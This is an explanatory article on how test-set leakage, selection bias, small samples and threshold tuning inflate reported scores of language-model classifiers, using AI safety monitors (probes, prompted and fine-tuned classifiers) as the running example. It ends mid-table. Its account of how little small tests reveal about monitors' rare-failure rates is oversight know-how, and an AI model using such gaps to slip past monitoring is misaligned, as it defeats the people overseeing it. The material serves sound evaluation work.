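# Test-set leakage and other evaluation errors in classifiers built on language models

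## What a classifier's test score estimates, and how small samples blur it

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. A classifier is a program that gives each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam". Engineers now build many classifiers out of language models because these models have already learned much about language, so they need few or no labelled examples for a new labelling task. Companies that run AI systems use such classifiers as safety monitors, which flag harmful requests, attacks on the system, or deceptive behaviour by the model being monitored.

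A classifier's builders estimate how good it is by running it on examples whose correct labels they know and reporting a score. With few labelled examples, the score is unreliable, partly because chance can raise or lower it. Systematic errors also affect the score, and they mostly raise it. The builders may use the same data to choose a classifier and to score it, test examples may reach the classifier before the test, or the test may contain cues that are missing in real use.

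Suppose a team wants a monitor that flags harmful requests to a chatbot. The team has 200 hand-labelled prompts, 100 harmful and 100 benign.

### Three ways to build the monitor

The quickest way to classify a prompt is to ask a language model. The team writes an instruction (roughly, "does the following request seek help in causing harm?"), appends the user's prompt, and reads the answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, defines a prompted classifier as one prompt paired with one language model. The prompt may contain a few worked examples (few-shot) or none (zero-shot). The output is usually yes or no, but it can also be a graded score. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted to find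 conversations that could lead to significant harm, but the models they prompted often refused to answer. So they gave the model two continuations, one rating the text high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and turned the model's probabilities for the two into a number between 0 and 1.

Fine-tuning turns a language model into a classifier by training it further on labelled examples of the task. This training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output. McKenzie and colleagues replaced the model's final layer, which converts its internal state into a next word, with a linear classification layer, then trained the whole model on synthetic examples. According to *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), fine-tuning is often the method of choice for monitoring when labelled training data exist.

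A probe leaves the language model as it is. While a model processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, the activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The simplest probe takes the activations $x_j$ of one layer at each of the $n$ tokens, multiplies them by a list of weights $w$, and averages:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Training finds the weights $w$ and an offset that best separate the harmful prompts from the benign ones. The chatbot already computes its activations to reply, so the probe adds almost no computation. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use six orders of magnitude less computation than language-model monitors.

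| | What training sets | What the builders choose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted classifier | Nothing | Language model, wording of the prompt, examples in the prompt, way of reading the answer, threshold if the answer is a score |
| Fine-tuned classifier | The model's weights and a new final layer | Starting model, learning rate, number of passes through the data, random seed, threshold |
| Probe | One weight per activation, and an offset | Model, layer, way of combining tokens, probe design, random seed, threshold |

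A configuration is one full set of choices from the right-hand column. In practice, there are soon many choices to make. McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of combining token activations, picked layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation, and looked at various prompt templates for each model. Kramár and colleagues tried eight alternatives to their detection prompt, saw no significant improvement, and kept the original. A prompted classifier has no fitting step, but information from labelled data can still enter it when a person looks at the scores and keeps the better wording.

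### Training, validation and test sets

Fitting and choosing both use up labelled data, so the team divides its 200 prompts into, say, a training set of 60, a validation set of 40 and a test set of 100. Half the prompts in each set are harmful. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) recommends keeping the same class proportions in every set, because a purely random split of a small dataset can leave one set with too few cases of one class.

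A classifier's weights are fitted to its training set, so its score there is almost useless for predicting its score on new examples. A large model's activations contain thousands of numbers per token, so a linear probe trained on 60 prompts has far more weights than examples. It can usually separate the 60 prompts perfectly even if their labels were assigned at random.

Researchers use the validation set to compare configurations, such as different layers, wordings or thresholds. Kramár and colleagues set each classifier's threshold by minimising a weighted sum of its error rates on validation data, with the heaviest weight on false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues used their development data to choose a probe design, the attention probe, but the softmax probe performed slightly better on the test sets.

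The test set is for scoring the final classifier once. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, would reserve the word "test" for data that play no role in development. By that standard, examples used to decide when to stop training are development data, even if they are labeled "test".

With only 200 prompts, splitting them into training and test sets hurts both. Each prompt in the test set is unavailable for training, so the monitor is probably somewhat worse than it could have been, and each prompt moved back into training makes the test score noisier. Retraining on all 200 prompts after the test will often produce a slightly better classifier, but Raschka points out that nobody can then score it, because no unseen prompts remain.

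### What the score is an estimate of

A test score estimates how well one fixed classifier performs on new cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. Baygin and colleagues write the corresponding error as

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[L(Y, f(X))]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $X$ an input, $Y$ its true label, $P$ the distribution that cases come from, and $L$ the loss, for example 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The average loss over the test set, a finite sample from $P$, estimates the expectation.

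The formula applies to one particular classifier, $f$. If the team retrains its probe with another random seed, it gets a different classifier whose true performance may differ, and the old score does not strictly apply. A claim such as "probes work well on this task" is about a learning procedure's performance averaged over the training sets it might have received, which Baygin and colleagues treat as a separate quantity. Cross-validation, which trains and tests on different parts of the data in turn, comes closer to measuring this average than a single test set does.

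The other restriction is $P$, the population the test examples come from. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) suggests treating test questions as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population, and the score as an estimate of the average over that population. For the monitor, the population is whatever produced the 200 prompts. If the harmful prompts came from a forum where people swap attacks, and the benign ones from a homework-help site, the score estimates how well the monitor tells forum attacks from homework questions. It does not estimate how well the monitor will perform on next month's users. Kramár and colleagues therefore built every test set from a different distribution than the training and validation data, and added very long inputs and automated attacks that were absent from the probes' training data.

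### Accuracy, recall, false-positive rate and AUROC

Suppose the probe gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1. Ten invented test prompts, sorted by score, are enough to compute the usual measures.

| Prompt | True label | Score | Flagged at 0.5 | Flagged at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 0.95 | yes | yes |
| B | harmful | 0.88 | yes | yes |
| C | benign | 0.81 | yes | yes |
| D | harmful | 0.71 | yes | yes |
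| E | harmful | 0.62 | yes | yes |
| F | benign | 0.58 | yes | no |
| G | harmful | 0.55 | yes | no |
| H | benign | 0.30 | no | no |
| I | benign | 0.12 | no | no |
| J | benign | 0.05 | no | no |

The monitor flags any prompt that scores above the decision threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags all five harmful prompts and two of the five benign ones. Recall, the share of harmful prompts it flags, is 5/5 or 100%. The false-positive rate, the share of benign prompts it flags, is 2/5 or 40%. Accuracy, the share of all prompts it labels correctly, is 8/10 or 80%.

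Raising the threshold to 0.6 leaves accuracy at 80%, but recall falls to 80% and the false-positive rate to 20%. So two quite different monitors can have the same accuracy. *Resolving power* (Beam, 2023) cites a result that picking a threshold amounts to stating how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. If only one prompt in a hundred were harmful, the monitor with the 0.5 threshold would be about 60% accurate, though its recall and false-positive rate would be the same as before.

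AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one. To estimate it, the team pairs every harmful prompt with every benign one, giving 25 pairs here, and counts the pairs in the right order. Prompts A and B outscore all five benign prompts, D and E outscore four each, and G outscores three, so 21 of the 25 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.84. A classifier that guesses at random would get about 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1. Beam notes that correcting the order of one adjacent pair, such as F and G, adds 1/25 wherever the pair is in the ranking.

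That indifference to position matters for monitors, which can only afford to flag the very top of the ranking. The attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. Yet on the test data, at a threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of low-stakes cases, their best probe caught just 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language-model monitor 55%. (One of their six test sets has 86 examples, half of them low-stakes. Flagging 1% of 43 cases means, in effect, flagging none, so on that set the figure rests on the score of the single highest-ranked low-stakes case.)

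### Random error and bias

Suppose a hundred teams each test the same monitor on their own fresh sample of 100 prompts. If the true accuracy is 80%, some teams will measure 76% and others 85%, but the average over all teams will be close to 80%. This scatter is random error. If every team instead tests on prompts that were also in the training set, the measurements will still scatter, but around a higher value, say 90%. The difference between the average measurement and the true accuracy is bias, which Raschka writes as $E[\hat\beta]-\beta$. Adding more test prompts with the same flaw reduces the random error but not the bias.

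Raschka observes that a bias that raises or lowers every candidate's score by the same amount does not change their ranking, so it does not affect a team that only wants to pick the best one. The reported performance will still be wrong.

For a proportion such as accuracy, the usual measure of random error is the standard error

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the measured proportion and $n$ the number of test cases. With 80% accuracy on 100 prompts this is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/100} = 0.04$, or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so from about 72% to 88%. Since $n$ stands under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many prompts. Recall has an even wider interval, because only harmful prompts count towards it: a recall of 80% on the team's 50 harmful test prompts has a standard error of 5.7 points and an interval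 from 69% to 91%.

Small samples also make the difference between two classifiers uncertain. If a probe scores 80% and a prompted classifier 85% on separate samples of 100 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 5.4 points, slightly more than the difference itself. Miller recommends running both classifiers on the same examples and analysing the differences example by example, since both tend to make mistakes on the same examples. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error drops to about 3.8 points without any extra examples, but a 5-point lead could still easily be due to chance.

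The formula gives slightly too narrow an interval on small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true accuracies and checked how often the 95% interval contained the truth. With 100 examples, it did 92.5% of the time. The formula fails at a perfect score because $p(1-p)$ is then zero, so 20 correct answers out of 20 would appear to prove 100% accuracy. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older correction for proportions. The Wilson interval is 71% to 87% for 80 correct out of 100, nearly the same as the formula gives, and 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20.

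In practice, test examples that resemble each other are a bigger problem, because both formulas assume that each example is drawn independently. Reading tests with several questions per passage violate this assumption, as would a set of attacks in which someone reworded each request five times. Miller found that allowing for such groups roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. If the team's 100 test prompts were 20 requests in five wordings each, and the monitor always classified all five the same way, the effective sample size would be 20 and the standard error would be 9 points instead of 4.

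### When nothing goes wrong in the test

Builders of monitors care most about rates near zero, and there the data run out soonest. Suppose the monitor raises no false alarm on 100 benign prompts. If its true false-positive rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean run would be $(1-p)^{100}$. This falls to 5% at $p \approx 0.03$, so a monitor that wrongly flags 3 benign prompts in every 100 would still pass the test one time in twenty. In general, solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

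$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, if an event doesn't occur in $n$ cases, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about $3/n$. Medical researchers have long used this rule to bound the rate of side effects that no trial participant had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also raises the question of how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

With 50 benign test prompts, the team therefore cannot establish a false-positive rate below about 6%, and even with all 100 of its benign prompts it could not establish one below 3%. Showing a rate under 0.1% takes about 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarms, or roughly 4,700 with one. The prompts must also be independent, so 3,000 rewordings of 50 questions would not be enough.

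Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same mathematics to tests in which people try to get harmful output from a model. Excluding a harm rate of 1% takes 299 clean trials, and AdvBench, a common set of 520 harmful prompts, has more than enough. A clean run of 520 trials provides very little evidence about rarer harms. It is 0.77 times as probable under a harm rate of 0.1% as under one of 0.05%, so it hardly favours either rate. Kaur still considers small tests adequate for common failures, and anyone can work out beforehand how rare a failure a test can exclude.

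Published false-positive rates can be based on very few false positives. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), which describes a monitor for policy violations, reports a false-positive rate of 0.42%, or one false alarm in 238 benign cases. The Wilson interval runs from 0.07% to 2.3%, so neither decimal place of the reported rate is reliable. The sample is still large enough to show that the monitor raises fewer false alarms than a zero-shot prompted classifier, which wrongly flagged 85 of the same 238 cases.

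### Why AUROC does not escape

A small sample can distort AUROC even though AUROC is computed from many pairs. Ten harmful prompts and 1,000 benign ones make 10,000 pairs, but each harmful prompt appears in 1,000 of them. If one of the ten happens to be an odd case with a low score, up to 1,000 pairs are ranked in the wrong order and AUROC drops by up to 0.1.

A formula by Hanley and McNeil from 1982 makes this exact. In the version that Cho, Matthews and Harel (2018), in *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, give, and leaving out tied scores, the variance of an estimated AUROC of $A$ with $n_+$ harmful and $n_-$ benign cases is

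$$\frac{A(1-A) + (n_+-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_--1)(Q_2-A^2)}{(n_+-1)(n_--1)}$$

with $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. These two terms approximate the chance that two random harmful cases both outscore one benign case, and the chance that one harmful case outscores two benign ones. (The approximation assumes a particular shape for the score distributions, so the results are good to perhaps the first digit or two.) As $n_-$ grows, the variance does not go to zero. It levels off at $(Q_2-A^2)/(n_+-1)$, which depends on the number of harmful cases alone.

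For an AUROC of 0.90 and ten harmful prompts, the standard error is 0.082 with ten benign prompts, 0.070 with a hundred and 0.069 with a thousand. The last 900 benign prompts barely reduce the error, and the 95% interval still runs from about 0.76 to the maximum of 1. With 50 of each class, as in the team's test set, the standard error is 0.033 and the interval runs from 0.84 to 0.96.

As a simpler guide, *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) uses $1/(2\sqrt{N})$ as a rough ceiling on the standard error, where $N$ is the size of the smaller class. This gives 0.079 for 40 cases and 0.041 for 150. The paper uses the ceiling to decide which tasks are worth scoring, and it deliberately overestimates the error for good classifiers. Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen (2025), in *powerROC*, mention a common rule of thumb of at least 100 cases in each class, and recommend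 an interval no wider than 0.1. By the Hanley and McNeil formula, 100 cases in each class just meet that target at an AUROC of 0.90, but at 0.75 the interval is about 0.14 wide. Testing on that many cases would take the team's entire dataset and leave nothing to train on.

### Errors that more test cases do not cure

These intervals account only for chance, so they are correct only if the score is unbiased. Selection bias arises when a team scores many configurations on the same data and reports the best score, which is partly luck. Leakage occurs when information that reaches the classifier during its construction makes the test easier than real use, for example when a test prompt also appears in the training data. Training and test sets can also share a shortcut. If all the harmful prompts in both sets came from one website, for example, a classifier can score well on both by detecting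 that website's formatting.

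## Picking the best of many candidates on the same data

The team with 200 labelled prompts now builds 20 versions of its monitor, with different random seeds, settings or wordings. Every version has a true accuracy of 80%, but the team does not know that. It runs all 20 on the same 100 prompts, keeps the version with the highest score, and reports that score, which will be about 87.5% on average.

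The extra 7.5 points are selection bias. They appear even though no test prompt leaked into training and each of the 20 scores, taken alone, is an unbiased estimate.

### Why the highest score is too high

A version's score is its true accuracy plus an error that depends on which 100 prompts were in the test. For any one version, this error is about as likely to raise the score as to lower it. The highest score among equally good versions is almost always too high, because those versions differ only in their errors. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, give the probability that at least one of $k$ equally good versions will score too high. It is $1-(1/2)^k$ if each version has an even chance of scoring too high and the errors are independent, which comes to 97% for five versions and nearly 100% for 20.

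To find the size of the excess, write the score of candidate $i$ as

$$S_i = p + SE \cdot Z_i$$

where $p$ is the true accuracy, $SE$ the standard error, and $Z_i$ a random draw from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Since $p$ and $SE$ are the same for every candidate, the highest score belongs to the candidate with the highest $Z_i$, and the average excess is

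$$\mathbb{E}[\max_i S_i] - p = SE \cdot m_k, \qquad m_k = \mathbb{E}[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_k)]$$

$m_k$ has no simple exact formula, but a computer can calculate it. A common approximation is $\sqrt{2\ln k}$. The chance that one draw exceeds a high value $t$ falls roughly as $e^{-t^2/2}$, so about one draw in $k$ exceeds $t$ when $k\,e^{-t^2/2}=1$, and solving for $t$ gives $\sqrt{2\ln k}$. The true chance is smaller than $e^{-t^2/2}$, so the approximation is too high. It is more than double the true value for two candidates, 31% too high for 20, and 15% too high for 1,000.

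| Candidates ($k$) | $m_k$ | $\sqrt{2\ln k}$ | Excess on 100 examples | Excess on 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 2.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 13.0 | 4.1 |

The last two columns assume that every candidate is 80% accurate and that their errors are independent. With 20 candidates and 100 examples, the standard error is 4 points, and $4 \times 1.87$ is about 7.5. (The bell curve is itself an approximation here. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution puts the winner's average score at just over 87%.)

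The bias grows fastest over the first few candidates. With 100 examples, going from one candidate to five adds 4.7 points of bias, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 3. More data reduces the bias slowly, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. *RobustModelMaker* (Barnard, 2026), a paper on software for small scientific datasets, likewise describes a bias that grows with the search space and shrinks slowly with sample size.

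The usual confidence interval does not correct for this selection, because its formula is valid only for a classifier that the team picked before looking at the scores. For a winner that scores 87.5% on 100 examples, the formula gives an interval from 81% to 94%, which excludes the true value of 80%.

Independent errors are the worst case. Versions of one monitor usually fail on many of the same prompts, so their scores rise and fall together. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, each error splits into a part $C$ that all candidates share and a part $U_i$ of its own:

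$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,C + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,U_i$$

The shared part moves every score by the same amount and averages out to zero, so it gives no candidate an advantage. The excess comes only from the candidates' own parts and becomes $SE\cdot\sqrt{1-\rho}\cdot m_k$. A correlation of 0.75 halves it, from about 7.5 points to 3.7 in the team's case. At 0.95 it would be 1.7 points. Picking the best of 20 near-copies of one classifier therefore inflates the score much less than picking the best of 20 different ones, and the number of candidates alone is a poor guide to the bias.

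### A score that is too high, and a poor choice

Selecting on noisy scores can make the reported score too high, and it can leave the team with a worse classifier than it could have had. Only the first happens in the example. All 20 versions are equally good, so the team loses nothing by deploying the winner, but anyone who relies on the reported 87.5% will see about 60% more errors than they expect (20 in 100 prompts instead of 12 or 13).

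Suppose a team compares 20 versions, one truly 84% accurate and the other 19 truly 80% accurate. On 100 examples with independent errors, the best version gets the highest score only about 21% of the time, compared with 5% for a random pick. The winner scores about 88% on average, but its true accuracy averages a little under 81%, so the team sees a gain of about eight points when the real gain is less than one. On 1,000 examples, the best version would get the highest score about 89% of the time. If the candidates' true accuracies differed by much more than the standard error, the best one would nearly always win, and the gap between the winner's score and its true accuracy would shrink towards zero.

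Selection can also distort comparisons between methods when one gets more attempts than another. Raschka points out that an equal bias leaves a ranking intact, but here the bias is larger for the method with more attempts. Suppose a team tries five configurations of a prompted classifier and 200 of a fine-tuned one, and all of them have a true accuracy of 80%. On 100 examples with independent errors, the best prompted classifier will score about 84.7% and the best fine-tuned one about 91%. Fine-tuning appears about six points better only because the team tried more configurations of it.

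### Tuning on data with nothing to learn

Varma and Simon measured the first kind of harm in a case where the right answer was known. They worked on microarray data, which has thousands of gene measurements per patient but few patients. They simulated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 20 samples in each of two classes and 6,000 measurements per sample. They drew both classes from the same distribution, so no classifier could do better than 50% error.

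On each dataset they tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation. Shrunken centroids assigns a sample to the class with the nearer average and has one setting to tune. The support vector machine, which draws a boundary between the classes, had two settings to tune. For each classifier they kept the settings with the lowest cross-validated error, then measured the true error on 20,000 fresh samples.

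The data were pure noise, so the true error was 50%. The lowest cross-validated error averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids and 41.7% for the support vector machine. On more than a fifth of the datasets, the estimate was over 20 points too low, so a researcher with one such dataset could easily have reported 70% accuracy.

Adjusting one setting was enough to make noise look like a useful signal. At 50% error and 40 samples, the standard error is 7.9 points, so picking the best of about ten independent candidates would produce an excess of 12.2 points. Cross-validated scores on data like these probably vary more than the simple formula allows, so fewer than ten candidates would be enough.

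Small samples alone do not seem to explain why classifiers score better than chance on noise. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* reports simulations in which accuracy on noise stayed at chance for every sample size when the test data played no part in building the classifier. Accuracy rose above chance only when the procedure pooled training and test data. When Varma and Simon used nested cross-validation, which repeats the tuning inside each training part, the estimated error for shrunken centroids averaged a slightly pessimistic 54.2%.

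*Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* notes that researchers tend to report the winning model's selection score as its performance. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* treats the choice among different methods as a second source of bias, in addition to tuning each method, and warns that reporting only the best result creates "a considerable optimistic bias".

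Searches have since grown much larger. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 life outcomes, such as school suspension or household income, on a sample of 2,121 families. With that many independent candidates of equal quality, the winner's score would be too high by about four standard errors. The team chose models on one set of data and scored them on another, and held back a further 2,121 families for one final run. Most outcomes were hard to predict, and even for the most predictable ones, the elaborate search typically improved little on a simple procedure.

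### When tuning makes the classifier worse

*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) is about validation overfitting, the second kind of harm. The paper's main classifier, kernel ridge regression, labels a new case by its similarity to the training cases. Its hyperparameters (settings that training does not adjust) control how quickly similarity falls with distance and how much the classifier smooths over individual cases.

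One experiment used 1,000 datasets of 64 examples, each generated from a known distribution. For each dataset, an optimiser adjusted the hyperparameters step by step to lower the cross-validated error, which fell at every step. The true error also fell at first, but after about 30 to 40 steps it began to rise because the optimiser was fitting chance patterns in the sample. Stopping the search earlier would have given a better classifier.

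The same effect appeared on 13 benchmark datasets, most of them real, with training sets of 140 to 1,300 examples. The simple version of the classifier had one distance setting, and the flexible version had a separate one for each input variable. The flexible version can reproduce the simple one exactly, so with perfect tuning it could never be worse. But it was significantly better on only one dataset and significantly worse on most. On a heart disease dataset with 170 training examples and 13 variables, the flexible version's test error was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version, although its score on the tuning criterion was better.

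They found much less score inflation than Varma and Simon did. They first tuned once on all the data and cross-validated with those settings, then compared this with tuning afresh within each training part. Tuning once looked better on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. The largest gap was on a breast cancer dataset with fewer than 300 examples.

One reason for the difference is that these datasets contain real patterns, so bad settings score clearly worse and few candidates come close to the best score. There were also only two hyperparameters, and similar settings give similar classifiers. In addition, Cawley and Talbot split the data again after tuning, whereas Varma and Simon examined the same score they had used to choose the winner. The 1.19 points are therefore not an upper limit for a team that reports its winning validation score.

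A bias of one point is still enough to change the result of a comparison. Cawley and Talbot tested three methods that performed about equally well under a fair procedure. They then tuned one of them with a widely used shortcut, which tunes on the first five random splits of the data and applies the median settings to all the splits. That method came out significantly better than the other two. The shortcut raised scores most where the tuning was least reliable, so it could make a poor tuning procedure look as good as a careful one.

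### Seeds, stopping points and thresholds in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can create many candidates almost without the team noticing. Each random seed produces a different candidate because it sets the starting weights of the new final layer and the order of the training examples. Each checkpoint, or saved state of the model during training, is also a candidate if the team keeps the one with the best validation score. Four learning rates, five seeds and a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data give the team 100 candidates. On its validation set of 40 prompts, the standard error at 80% accuracy is 6.3 points. Even with a correlation of 0.75 between the candidates' scores, the winner's validation score would be about 8 points too high. The 100 test prompts can still give an unbiased score for the winner if the team has not used them to choose it.

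*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) showed how much a seed can matter. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a standard language model at the time, 2,100 times across four tasks. They used a version with 340 million parameters, far fewer than today's large models have. For each task, they kept every setting fixed except two seeds, one for the final layer's starting weights and one for the order of the data. On three of the tasks, they tried all combinations of 25 seeds of each kind, making 625 runs per task.

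On RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence implies another, earlier papers had reported about 70% accuracy for BERT on the validation set. The best of the 625 runs reached 77.3%. On another task, the best run scored higher than newer models that were supposed to be better. The expected best score was still rising at the largest number of runs, and it was higher when each run was scored ten times per pass through the data instead of only at the end.

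These are validation scores, and the RTE validation set has only 277 examples. An accuracy of 70% on that set has a standard error of 2.75 points, so the best of 625 equally good models with independent errors would score about 78.5% by luck alone. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.75, luck would account for about 4 of the 7 points gained. Measuring how much of the gain was real would require testing the winners on separate data.

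Some of the gain from picking the best seed was probably real. On the smaller tasks, some runs failed outright and did little better than always giving the most common label, so avoiding bad seeds has real value. Dodge and colleagues also compared the best seed with the worst on each task and found significant differences throughout. However, they picked those seeds from the same runs that they then tested, which exaggerates the differences. Among 25 equally good seeds, the top and bottom averages would typically differ enough to give a p-value a little under 0.01. Five of their eight p-values lie between 0.003 and 0.033, which is about what luck would give, while the other three are far smaller. One set of starting weights came first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last, which is more convincing evidence because luck on one validation set does not carry over to a different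 one.

For early stopping, they advised starting many runs, dropping the weakest after 20% to 30% of training on most tasks, and finishing the rest. This saves computation and gives a better model for the same budget. It also means scoring every run on the validation set at least twice, which makes those scores even less suitable for reporting.

Thresholds are also candidates, and they may be the most important ones for monitors. If the team sets its threshold just above the highest score among the 20 benign validation prompts, the false-positive rate on those prompts is zero by construction. But a new benign prompt is as likely as any of those 20 to have the highest score of all 21, so the expected false-positive rate in use is 1/21, or nearly 5%.

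### When each candidate depends on earlier scores

The formula for the excess assumes that the team lists its candidates before seeing any scores. In practice, teams look at a score, change something, and test again. This adaptive choice can produce a much larger excess, because every score reveals some information about the test labels.

In an extreme case, 101 classifiers guess at random on the same 100 prompts. The standard error of each score is 5 points, so the luckiest classifier will score about 63%. Reversing all the answers of every classifier that scored below 50% raises the average score of the 101 to 54%. A majority vote among them will then be right on about 79% of these prompts, but it will still be right only 50% of the time on new prompts.

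The vote does better than the luckiest guesser because it combines a little information from all 101 scores. With $n$ examples, its excess at first grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, much faster than the luckiest guesser's, which is $\sqrt{2\ln k}$ times the standard error. A builder who keeps every change that raised the score by a point and drops every change that lowered it is unintentionally fitting the monitor to chance features of the test set in a similar way, though less efficiently.

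### Reused test sets that held up

Thousands of researchers have tuned models on the most popular machine learning benchmarks for years, so adaptive choice could have made scores on them misleading. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs on which researchers had competed for almost a decade. They built new test sets by following the original instructions as closely as they could, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, and ran old and new models on them.

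Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Later models lost less than earlier ones, even though they had had more opportunity to adapt to the old test sets, which is evidence against severe overfitting. Each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, and each point gained on the old ImageNet test set to about 1.1.

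Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. To support this, they built three ImageNet test sets that drew on the same pool of photographs but differed in how consistently human workers had agreed with the label. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set that best matched the original agreement rate and 2.1 points higher on the set with the highest agreement. They acknowledge that their data cannot rule out one kind of overfitting, which would lower every model's accuracy by roughly the same amount.

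Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, provides a cleaner test. It splits each test set into a public part, which is used to show contestants their scores during the contest, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. The split is usually random, so a gap between the two scores cannot come from one part having harder examples. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared the two scores across 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. They found little or no overfitting in most contests, and even among the top submissions the effect was typically below one point of accuracy. They question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes results more reliable, and suspect that differences between test data and real use are a more pressing problem.

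This is strong evidence, because the contestants chose adaptively, had a strong incentive to raise their scores, and used many kinds of model. It also agrees with the formula. Among the contests scored by accuracy whose sizes Roelofs and colleagues list, the median public test set has 3,000 examples. For 1,000 equally good candidates with 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.75, the formula gives an expected excess of 4.6 points on 200 examples, 1.2 points on 3,000, and 0.6 points on 10,000.

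Roelofs and colleagues examined the contests with unusually large gaps between public and private scores. They traced some of the gaps to test sets that were not split at random and others to very small test sets. One contest had 400 public and 100 private examples, and another had 209 of each. With 209 examples on each side and 80% accuracy, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 4 points even without overfitting, so contests this small give little evidence for or against it.

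Whether overfitting is also rare on a few hundred examples depends on why it was so rare on larger test sets. One of two explanations Recht and colleagues offer is that researchers build only on clear improvements, which limits how much they learn from the test set. This works with 10,000 examples, where a two-point gain is clearly more than noise. But a gain of that size on 200 examples is mostly noise, so a team that waited for clear improvements would rarely change anything.

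The other explanation is that the models researchers try are similar and make many of the same mistakes. Similarity does not depend on the size of the test set, so this protection should also hold for small test sets. It probably explains why tuning two hyperparameters did so little harm to Cawley and Talbot's classifiers, even on small datasets. The protection will be weaker for a team that compares prompted classifiers, probes and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, because these differ more than two settings of one method do.

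Kaggle contestants know that a private test set will decide the ranking, so they have reason to distrust a lucky public score. The builders of a monitor usually have no such check until the monitor is in use. On a test set of a few hundred examples, the best of many scores is likely to be several points too high unless the candidates are nearly identical or one is clearly better than the rest.

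## Tuning prompts on labelled examples in zero-shot and few-shot classifiers

A zero-shot classifier can still depend on hundreds of labelled examples if they were used to tune its instruction. Suppose a team writes an instruction for its monitor, runs it on all 200 labelled prompts, reads the mistakes, and rewords the instruction. It does this 30 times and keeps the wording with the highest score. The classifier is zero-shot by the usual definition, because the final instruction contains no examples. But its score is probably too high, because the team chose the best of 30 scores on the same prompts. Another team with no labels also cannot expect to write an equally good instruction on its first attempt.

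### Three kinds of few-shot learning

"Few-shot" is just as ambiguous, because a classifier with five examples in its prompt may have needed only those five labels, or several hundred more to choose the wording, the examples and their order. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, distinguish three settings by the labelled data builders can use.

| Setting | Data to learn from | Data to choose the prompt and other settings |
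|---|---|---|
| Tuned few-shot learning | A few examples of the task | A large validation set for the same task |
| Multi-distribution few-shot learning | A few examples of the task | Datasets for other tasks |
| True few-shot learning | A few examples of the task | The same few examples |

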